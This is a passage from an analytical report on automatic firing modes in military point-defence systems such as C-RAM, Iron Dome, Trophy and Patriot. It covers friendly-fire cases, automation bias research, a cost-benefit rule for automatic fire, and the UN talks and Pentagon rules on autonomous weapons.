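Even a narrow burst can endanger a squad on foot. For a rough calculation, suppose the dangerous sector covers 20 degrees of the circle (an invented figure) and nine soldiers are within range, each equally likely to be in any direction from the tank. Each soldier has a 1 in 18 chance of being in the sector, so the chance that at least one is there is 1 − (17/18)⁹, or about 40%. Soldiers can lower this risk if they know which side the attack will probably come from, but in an ambush they often don't.

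There is little evidence about whether Trophy has injured anyone nearby. The speaker at the Red Cross meeting in March 2016 said that nobody had reported any civilian casualties from Trophy. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the same about the 2014 war, but they cite the report of that meeting, so both claims come from one source. The claim does not cover Israeli soldiers, and the report does not describe how anyone had looked for casualties. After a firefight in a town, investigators would also struggle to tell a fragment of Trophy's projectile from a fragment of the missile it hit.

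Trophy's danger to people nearby should be compared with the danger they would face without it, when the warhead would explode against the tank. Existing explosive reactive armour, which blows outwards when a warhead hits it, also endangers soldiers on foot and nearby vehicles, according to a US Army budget document. Trophy could therefore make it safer to walk beside a tank under attack, particularly if it breaks up most warheads without setting them off. The Army collected directly relevant data in 2017, when it measured the fragments from seven real interceptions to estimate injuries to soldiers on foot. DOT&E's public report gives the number of those tests but not their results.

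## What supervisors of an automatic mode can and cannot do

Before an attack, people set an automatic weapon's target criteria, mark the area to defend and decide whether crews may use automatic mode. During an engagement, supervisors of all but the fastest systems have some chance to refuse or halt a shot, but the Patriot air defence system's record in Iraq shows how easily they can fail to use that chance. After an engagement, investigators can find out what went wrong, and the military can change the settings, software or training.

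### What the timing allows

Automatic mode can leave a person less time to act than approval mode does. An operator who has to approve a shot can use the whole decision window, because the system waits. In automatic mode the computer fires as soon as it is ready, so the supervisor has only the time between the track appearing on the screen and the shot.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that several close-in weapons, including Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, need about six seconds from detection to firing in this mode. If tracking takes two of those seconds, as it does for MANTIS, the supervisor has at most four seconds to veto. The operator in the earlier mortar example had about nine seconds to approve. The supervisor has longer when the gun must wait for a slow shell to come within range.

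| System | Control beforehand | Control during an engagement | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RAM gun | Strong: speed limits, safe-fire zones, rules on leaving permission to fire open | Real for a single shell; in a barrage, often only a command that stops all firing | Real: a team in Iraq analysed each attack, usually within a day for major ones |
| Iron Dome | Strong: defended places, safety margin, radar sensitivity | Real for scattered rockets; weak in a saturation attack or close to the border | Real: the air force repaired a fault during the May 2023 fighting |
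| Trophy | Nearly all the control there is: on or off, protection zones, where infantry walk | None over a single shot; the crew can switch the system off before the next one | Possible, but combat evidence is hard to read and test results are secret |

A C-RAM supervisor who stops all firing because one track looks wrong leaves the base open to every other shell in the barrage, which is a strong reason to hesitate. Correcting a mistake depends on somebody noticing it, which is much easier when a drone is lost than when someone outside the base is injured.

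### Patriot before 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its semi-automatic mode requires an operator to approve each engagement, while its automatic mode only allows the operator to veto engagements. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, in a war where the risk of a mistaken shot hardly counted. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where objects are much easier to confuse. Its automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the software.

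When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for manual control. According to Hawley, the Army left the war with great confidence in automatic operation. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account.

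The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge asking the aircraft to identify itself, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. The British inquiry found many contributory causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were therefore very broad. The inquiry thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.
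- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.
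- Planners had set the return route without taking the Patriot batteries into account.
- The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry added that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation blamed the failed identification equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British inquiry also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes.

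According to the British account, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, although writers often cite the case as a failure of automatic mode. If that account is right, a person approved the shot, and the case shows that approval can fail for the same reasons as supervision.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

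On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker looked for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

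Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile. Their reports reinforced one another, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, since two copies of the same system can easily make the same mistake.

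The two accounts of the order may describe the same words, because telling the batteries to ready their launchers was in effect an order to fire. Whether the radar tracked the jet or produced a false track is harder to settle. Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), also describes the jet as misclassified. If the radar tracked the jet but gave it the wrong label, a supervisor with good information on friendly flights could have matched the track to the jet. If the track was false, nothing about it would have indicated an aircraft.

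Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Central Command, however, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the later review probably did not uphold the recommendation.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate.

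They found that the Army had trained its crews to run drills instead of questioning the machine. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley reports that operators were never taught this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that said officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

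Hawley concludes that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the person at the console has the authority to object but doesn't know enough to use it. The crews did what the Army had taught them, and Hawley traces their errors mainly to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Hawley had a personal stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But others reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not the war that took place, and recommended more operator control.

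After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force increased human control by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission. Hawley writes that the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to check the software's classifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests.

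### Why Patriot is an imperfect guide

Patriot had to find a few enemy missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The share of a defence's engagements that hit friendly aircraft is

F = N_f p / (N_f p + N_e q)

where N_f is the number of friendly flights, p is the chance that the defence shoots down any one of them, N_e is the number of enemy weapons and q is the chance that the defence engages each of those. In Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. It also engaged all nine missiles that threatened its areas, so F was 2/(2 + 9), or 18%. To bring F down to 1%, the Army would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties.

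Target identification is easier for weapons that shoot only at shells. A mortar shell is far smaller than an aircraft and falls in a steep, predictable arc, so a C-RAM gun is much less likely to mistake an aircraft for a shell than Patriot was to mistake a descending jet for a missile. An aircraft near a C-RAM gun is mainly at risk of flying through the line of fire. If the gun fires at a false track, no one is aboard the target. Iron Dome falls between Patriot and C-RAM in difficulty because it also engages drones and so has to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones.

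Aircraft are still difficult for modern defences too. According to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an American cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, in an apparent friendly-fire incident. Both aviators ejected safely. It is unclear which firing mode the ship was using.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, several times longer than a C-RAM crew usually gets, and still made the wrong decision. The Patriot cases therefore probably understate how hard it is for a supervisor to catch an error by a weapon used only against shells, though they probably overstate how often such a weapon will pick the wrong target.

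### A wider study of air defence

Bode and Watts looked for the same problems across the whole field by cataloguing 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. The catalogue covers 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defences and six defences against ballistic missiles, and includes Phalanx, MANTIS and Iron Dome. They relied on public sources, such as manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. Where they could, they recorded how quickly each system responds and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough signs of how much is left to people.

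Bode and Watts then examined five disasters in detail: the two Patriot shootdowns and the shootdowns of three airliners, Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. They conclude that operators often lack time to deliberate, enough awareness of what is happening around them, or an understanding of how the software reaches its results. The crew that shot down Flight 752 had about ten seconds to interpret its radar data and could not reach its superiors. Bode and Watts argue that when these things are missing, human control is "meaningless", even if a person formally makes the decision. They also argue that routine use of such systems has made this reduced role seem normal.

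The catalogue is weaker evidence than the case studies, and Bode and Watts call its entries indicative, not definite. They acknowledge that manufacturers and governments may overstate or understate what a system can do, that "autonomous" has no fixed meaning in these sources, and that the rules under which crews fire are mostly secret. A system that has an automatic mode may rarely operate in it.

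The case studies show how human control fails but not how often, because Bode and Watts chose disasters and did not compare them with occasions when an operator stopped a mistaken shot. All five cases involved crewed aircraft, and they provide little evidence about automatic mode. The officers on the *Vincennes* misread a display that was correct, and Bode and Watts think the battery near Tehran was probably in manual mode. Nobody has established the mode used against Flight 17, and the Tornado's attackers launched the missile themselves. Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case is the only account that clearly points to an automatic launch.

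Bode and Watts also left out active protection systems and suggest them for later research. Under their conditions, a Trophy crew would lack meaningful control over a shot simply because it had too little time, no matter how well it understood the system.

### Automation bias and long watches

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that told them when to act. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

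Experts make similar errors. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was all correct. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The experiment had no group without advice, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing good advice.

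In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were less so. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is better evidence of how trust varies with knowledge than of how a trained crew would behave.

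People supervising an automatic system miss more of its failures when they have other duties. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people became much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes, but they caught them very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. A C-RAM crew would therefore probably do better if one soldier only checked tracks, though a four-person cell has few people to spare for that.

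Attention declines during long watches even without automation. In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report its rare double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour watch.

Mackworth's result applies only partly to C-RAM and Iron Dome, because their radars detect the threats and an alarm directs the crew to the screen. The crew still has to know which aircraft are nearby, and a soldier whose attention has wandered cannot work that out in a few seconds. In their first two years in Iraq, C-RAM guns together made only about one interception a week, so individual crews must have waited a long time between engagements.

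Experience alone may not correct automation bias either. Suppose 99 of every 100 tracks the software flags are real shells. An operator who approves all of them is right 99% of the time and gets almost no practice at refusing. Trainers therefore have to present false alarms far more often than they occur in service, which is what Hawley means by training crews on "tough cases".

### Control through design and settings

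Many people who accept these weapons reply that control lies mainly in design, testing and settings, so a supervisor's weakness in the last few seconds matters less. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has taken a similar view of Phalanx and Iron Dome. In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, it wrote that both seem to stay within meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, target munitions and allow a human override. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, likewise recommends a set of practices that together guard against mistaken engagements.

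Decisions made away from the console also affect safety. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, cites a study of aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage of development. Most of the British findings on the Tornado also concern choices made before the crew's final minute. Narrower missile criteria, the missing identification codes or a different return route might each have saved the aircraft, even if the crew had still misjudged the track on their screen.

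But Patriot also shows how control exercised before an engagement can fail. Testers found the classification problem years before the war, but the Army neither fully fixed it nor told its crews. *Machine Failing* describes a 1991 case in which a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the system's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for that long without restarting it.

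Even a setting that commanders add as a safeguard can cause an accident. The standby rule was meant to prevent another loss like that of the Tornado, but it meant that an ordinary order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. Nobody seems to have made sure that everyone in the chain of command understood the change. Settings also depend on assumptions about the coming war. When those are wrong, the supervisor is the only safeguard left, and supervision is hardest then because neither the software nor the training prepared the crew for the situation.

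The reply is therefore stronger for some weapons than for others. A C-RAM gun's speed and path tests rule out most aircraft however tired the supervisor is, but they do not protect people under the line of fire. A deliberate change to Iron Dome's sensitivity caused the false alarm of March 2018, so settings can cause errors as well as prevent them. Trophy depends on design and settings more than the other two do, but its test results are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well that control works.

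## Why militaries accepted automatic fire against munitions, and the objections

Phalanx went to sea in 1980, but governments did not begin discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations until 2014. By then, dozens of countries owned or were developing defences that could fire at a missile or shell without anyone approving the shot. Militaries and their supporters give several reasons for allowing this, which apply much better to some of these weapons than to others.

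### The reasons and their weak points

The most familiar reason is lack of time. Scharre and Horowitz write that militaries have used automatic modes where attacks arrive so fast that people could not approve each engagement "and still defend effectively". Tank crews always face this problem, but C-RAM and Iron Dome operators usually face it only when many weapons arrive together. Speed alone does not justify automatic fire. Most countries have banned landmines that target people, even though a mine reacts faster than any sentry.

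Supporters add that the target is an object. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that these defences "only target objects (missiles, rockets or aircraft), not people". But most military aircraft carried people at the time, so the argument works only for systems such as a gun that fires solely at shells. It doesn't cover Patriot, which can also fire at aircraft and killed three airmen in 2003. People near the target are also at risk, because the metal Trophy fires at a grenade can hit a soldier standing in the same direction.

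A munition's flight also shows that it is hostile, because few harmless things pass Phalanx's tests of path and speed. But speed and direction cannot distinguish a fighter from a farmer carrying a rifle. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper and later worked in the Pentagon office that revised the Directive, draws a similar contrast in the 2025 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He finds it easier to imagine a machine that reliably recognises enemy ships or planes than one that judges whether an individual is a combatant.

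However, the tests can be wrong when something harmless moves like a weapon. A jet descending towards its own base approaches it as an incoming weapon would, and in 2018 Iron Dome's software mistook machine-gun bullets for rockets.

Supporters also point out that the weapon works in a small area for a short time. Scharre and Horowitz describe these defences as used narrowly to protect occupied vehicles and bases. A C-RAM burst lasts seconds and reaches about two kilometres, whereas Harpy searches a wide area. But the system may be permitted to fire at any point over a long period, as when a crew leaves Trophy on for a whole operation.

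The operators are usually beside the weapon, which Scharre and Horowitz value because someone there can override the hardware if the software fails or an enemy hacks it. The operators also share the danger, so they have a strong interest in keeping the system working. But they share only the danger from incoming weapons, not the danger that falling fragments pose to people outside the fence. A frightened crew also has strong reason to fire when in doubt.

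Finally, a wasted shot does little harm compared with a missed threat. Haimovich, the Israeli air defence commander, reasoned this way when he chose to intercept more readily in quiet periods. Holding fire can be disastrous, as in May 1987, when two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. But a mistake can do more than waste an interceptor, as in 2018, when Israeli shelling followed a false alarm. Even a correct interception can drop debris on residential areas.

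### When firing at once is better than waiting

A simple rule combines most of these reasons. Automatic fire is better than waiting for approval when

pL > (1 − p)W + c

- p is the probability that the track is a real threat.
- L is the loss that the defender avoids by firing now instead of after approval.
- W is the harm done by a wrong shot. (In the timing calculations, W stood for the decision window.)
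- c is the cost of the interceptor.

Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which automatic fire makes sense:

p* = (W + c)/(L + W)

L is only the damage that results from waiting for an operator to approve the shot, not all the damage the incoming weapon could do. If the operator has plenty of time, L is close to zero, however deadly the weapon.

All the values in these examples are invented. They measure harm in deaths and treat $10 million as equivalent to one death.

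When a tank is hit in open country, one crew member dies on average. The protection system stops 90% of grenades, and approval would always come too late, so L is 0.9. Nobody is nearby, so only one wrong shot in 1,000 kills anyone. The interceptor costs $100,000.

**A tank among infantry.** Nine soldiers are around the tank, and on average half a soldier is in the dangerous sector. If a fifth of the soldiers in that sector die, each shot kills 0.1 people. This applies to correct shots as well as wrong ones, so W rises to 0.1 and L falls to 0.8. (L would fall by less if the grenade would have hurt some of the same soldiers anyway.)

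At a base under an air corridor, a shell that lands kills 0.05 people on average, because most people have taken cover. The gun stops 80% of shells if it fires at once and 70% if it waits for approval, so L is 0.005. One false track in 100 is an aircraft with 20 people aboard, and the gun brings down half of the aircraft it fires at, so W is 0.1. A burst costs $10,000.

When the same base is under a barrage, the operator cannot review most of the tracks, so waiting for approval means not firing at them. L rises to 0.04.

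| Case | L | W | c | Automatic fire favoured when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in open country | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.2% |
| Tank among infantry | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 12% |
| Base, single shell | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 96% |
| Base, barrage | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 72% |

The tank in open country should fire at almost anything that might be a grenade. The base should wait for approval before firing at a single shell unless the software is nearly certain, but the case for automatic mode is much stronger during a barrage. The interceptor's price hardly matters, since setting c to zero would lower each threshold by only about one percentage point. The low cost of a wasted shot is therefore a good argument for automatic fire only where a wrong shot is unlikely to hurt anyone.

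In a very crowded street, the rule can forbid automatic fire altogether. If each shot killed one bystander on average, L for the tank would be 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and firing would not be justified even if the grenade were certain to be real. The commander would have to switch the system off before entering the street, because nobody could make that judgement during the attack.

The rule also assumes that an operator would refuse every wrong shot. If the operator would refuse only a fraction k of them, automatic fire adds less harm, and kW replaces W. With k at one half, the threshold for the base falls from 96% to 93% for a single shell and from 72% to 57% in a barrage. Poor operator training therefore makes automatic fire look better by comparison, and a commander could use it to justify removing the operator when it would be better to improve the training.

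Operators don't know p. It depends on the software's criteria and on how many harmless objects are in the sky, which can change within an hour. Commanders have to estimate p when they choose the mode, and the mode may stay in place after the estimate has become wrong.

The calculation also counts all deaths equally, whereas the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. A commander who saved five soldiers but killed four residents outside the base would have reduced the total number of deaths but might still have broken the law.

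The rule also leaves out how a good defence affects the war as a whole. A government whose towns are well protected risks less by attacking its enemy and can fight for longer before its own public objects. But it may also feel less pressure to invade to stop the rockets. With Iron Dome in place, Israel ended its 2012 campaign in Gaza after eight days without a ground invasion but sent in troops in 2014, so the system alone did not determine whether Israel invaded. An operator deciding about one rocket cannot change these effects, but a government can consider them when it decides whether to attack.

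### The case for a proven practice

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz makes the strongest case for the existing practice. An operator normally controls Phalanx directly and switches to automatic mode only when there are more threats than a human can track and engage. Horowitz writes that the Navy has "used [it] safely for decades", including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. In this view, people exercise judgement twice before the gun fires by itself, first when a commander authorises its use to protect the ship and again when an operator turns on automatic mode. Both can be held responsible for the result.

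Horowitz would drop the terms human "in" and "on" the loop because they suggest continuous supervision, which even many ordinary weapons lack, such as artillery shells that can't be recalled once fired. Horowitz would instead require an informed human decision before the use of force, and argues that a machine can safely do more after that decision when the battlefield is "cleaner". Airspace containing only incoming missiles is among the cleanest battlefields.

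The Phalanx gun's safety record is good but not perfect. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the US Navy ship *El Paso* fired again at a target drone that it had already hit, and rounds struck the nearby *Iwo Jima*, killing one person. In February 1991, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at radar decoys launched by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship. Both accidents harmed people or ships near the target, which is also the main danger on land. A few accidents in over four decades is a low number for a gun that so many navies use, but outsiders cannot calculate an accident rate without knowing how many hours crews spent in automatic mode near other ships or aircraft.

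The record at sea is also weaker evidence for land, where a base may have a city just outside its fence.

### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch would restrict

Neither of the best-known humanitarian critics asks for a ban on shooting down rockets automatically. In an August 2026 working paper for the UN talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". These are objects that are military in themselves, such as a tank or a missile, as opposed to a house that becomes a lawful target because soldiers are using it.

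This distinction suits automatic weapons. A mortar shell remains a weapon until it lands, so the person who switches on the gun can predict what kind of thing it will fire at. A house may stop being a lawful target when the soldiers leave, and a machine might not detect the change. Systems that fire only at munitions would pass this test. They would have more difficulty meeting another limit that the Red Cross suggested in 2021, which was to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. A C-RAM gun in Baghdad or a tank fitted with Trophy in a town could hardly comply.

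Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the Directive in 2023. They concede that exempting defences against materiel targets, meaning objects such as rockets, "may be legitimate". They call the exempt weapons semi-autonomous, although the exemption is for operator-supervised ones. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, bans autonomous weapons that target people, and requires states to keep meaningful control over the others. Under that treaty, a defence that fires only at objects would still have to meet a standard of control, and Trophy could meet it only if decisions made before the attack counted as meaningful control.

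The same review points to a change in the definition of an unintended engagement that matters for falling debris. The 2012 Directive defined it as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording leaves out harm to bystanders from a shot at the intended target, although a Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition. If Human Rights Watch is right, a burst that destroyed a shell and injured a family outside the base would not count as an unintended engagement.

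### Did practice lower the standard?

Bode and Watts object to how the practice developed as well as to its results. They define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour, and they argue that states can create one without stating it, by acting in a certain way for long enough. As engineers gave air defence systems more tasks, the operator's job changed from active control to passive supervision. The steps were small, but together they left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Militaries responded to accidents by adjusting tactics, but did not reconsider whether they should have delegated so much.

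Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" partly because an operator can be helpless in a particular engagement, and partly because the phrase "human control" has come to mean less over the years, as people apply it to roles they would once have considered inadequate. They fear that diplomats will write a rule requiring meaningful human control when militaries have already settled for much less in practice. They want states to disclose how crews operate these weapons, and a treaty to require that operators understand the system, know the situation and have a real chance to question the machine's choice.

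Statements made since Bode and Watts published in 2021 partly support their argument. Horowitz explains that the US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because many existing precision-guided weapons would not meet the level of supervision it implies. So existing practice determines which standard the government will accept, much as Bode and Watts describe. But Horowitz's examples here are guided and unguided weapons in general, so air defence may have had little to do with the American position.

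It is also hard to show that the standard fell. Nobody knows what level of control states would have demanded if Phalanx had never existed, and a lower standard might be reasonable if close supervision had proved to add little safety. Bode and Watts have a stronger case on the lack of debate. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that concerns about autonomous weapons usually involved future systems, and argued that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was "almost certainly wrong". If everyone assumes this, a weapon escapes scrutiny simply because it has long been in service.

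### The text of the UN talks

The UN discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts spent three years drafting common language on lethal autonomous weapons. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system can still qualify if a person set the target parameters or if its use destroys only objects. That wording covers a C-RAM gun in automatic mode, and Trophy whenever it is on. But the draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

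In the last week of talks, delegates argued over where human selection ends. *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law institute at the US military academy, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the core of the definition. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the 1 September debate in an automatic transcript. Israel's delegate said the essential question was who determines the target, rather than exactly when that decision is carried out. Norway's delegate understood the exception for human-chosen targets to cover one particular vehicle or one group together in space and time, such as a convoy on a certain road.

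China's delegate objected to requiring the operator to determine the moment of engagement, because weapons set off by their targets have existed since the First World War. The requirement would have brought many weapons that China considers non-autonomous into the definition.

On 4 September, the final day, the chair put the group's understanding on record. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. A defensive weapon can therefore still meet the definition. The chair also said that if a system chooses its own targets within a class, that class does not count as a specific group that people have selected.

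A C-RAM gun therefore stays within the definition when it is permitted to fire at anything heading for the base. If the operator approves firing at one particular shell, that use of the gun should fall outside the definition, because the operator has chosen a specific target. Approval to fire at several shells together is harder to classify. On Norway's reading, a barrage that the operator has seen and identified might be a specific group, like the convoy, but shells that have not yet appeared on the screen could not be.

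The December draft would prohibit only those autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. For the others, it would call on states to limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, define a perimeter, and provide a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Fixed point defences already meet most of these conditions. Trophy would meet them less easily, because its perimeter moves with the tank and switching it off cannot stop a shot already under way.

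The group adopted its report by consensus that night, and Italy's disarmament delegation (2026) announced that all 128 states had agreed on the basic elements. At the following week's preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted, so some measures in the December draft may not have survived. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Before joining the consensus, Turkey said it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. That reading would allow a crew to switch on an active protection system and let it fire individual shots automatically.

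The report is not binding. At the Review Conference that ended on 21 November, states agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the result more favourably, as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, but also reports that Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing".

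### A choice or a consequence of buying the equipment?

The US Army originally told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, then reversed that instruction under pressure during the 1991 Gulf War. Both decisions were deliberate, but crews kept using the mode in 2003, in a war that it suited much less well.

The Army got C-RAM to Iraq within a year of the request, but it still changed the naval weapon's ammunition and, by its own accounts, had soldiers approve the targets. A military can therefore buy a weapon quickly without giving up human approval.

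Requiring human approval to fire would have made Trophy useless, so the Army's decision to buy it for its tanks included the decision to let it fire automatically. The Pentagon test office's public reports on the purchase deal with the number of threats stopped, the weight of the equipment, and fragments. That focus is consistent with officials treating automatic fire as a property of the product rather than a separate policy question. But test reports would not normally cover a policy debate, so they cannot rule one out.

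The clearest deliberate choice to accept automatic fire came with the 2012 Directive. Horowitz explains that the Pentagon left defences of bases and ships out of the additional review because its existing procedures were enough to ensure their safety, and that such weapons had existed for decades. American officials thus considered the practice and approved it in writing, 32 years after Phalanx entered service. Bode and Watts are right that practice came before policy, but calling American acceptance merely tacit has been misleading since 2012.

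Their description fits many other countries better. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that few states had any guidelines on autonomy in future weapons, with the United States a notable exception. A navy that bought Phalanx got its automatic mode too, whether or not anyone had discussed when to use it. The rules for using these modes are mostly secret, so some governments may have debated the matter carefully in private.

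## How DoD Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defensive systems

Three senior Pentagon officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before troops use it. The Directive exempts a weapon from this review if an operator supervises it, it fires only at objects, and it defends a base or crewed vehicle against an attack that is very fast or very large. C-RAM fits this description. Trophy fits only if supervision can mean little more than being able to turn the system off. Iron Dome fits more clearly when it defends a base than when it defends a town.

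Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators. These rules come from the directive's 2023 text. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but the Pentagon did not appear to have replaced the text by early December.

### What the senior review adds

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for approval before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for approval before fielding. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins only after a review of the preliminary design, so a service can do considerable work before it needs approval. Fielding means any operational use, and a commander cannot avoid the approval by calling the weapon a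 prototype.

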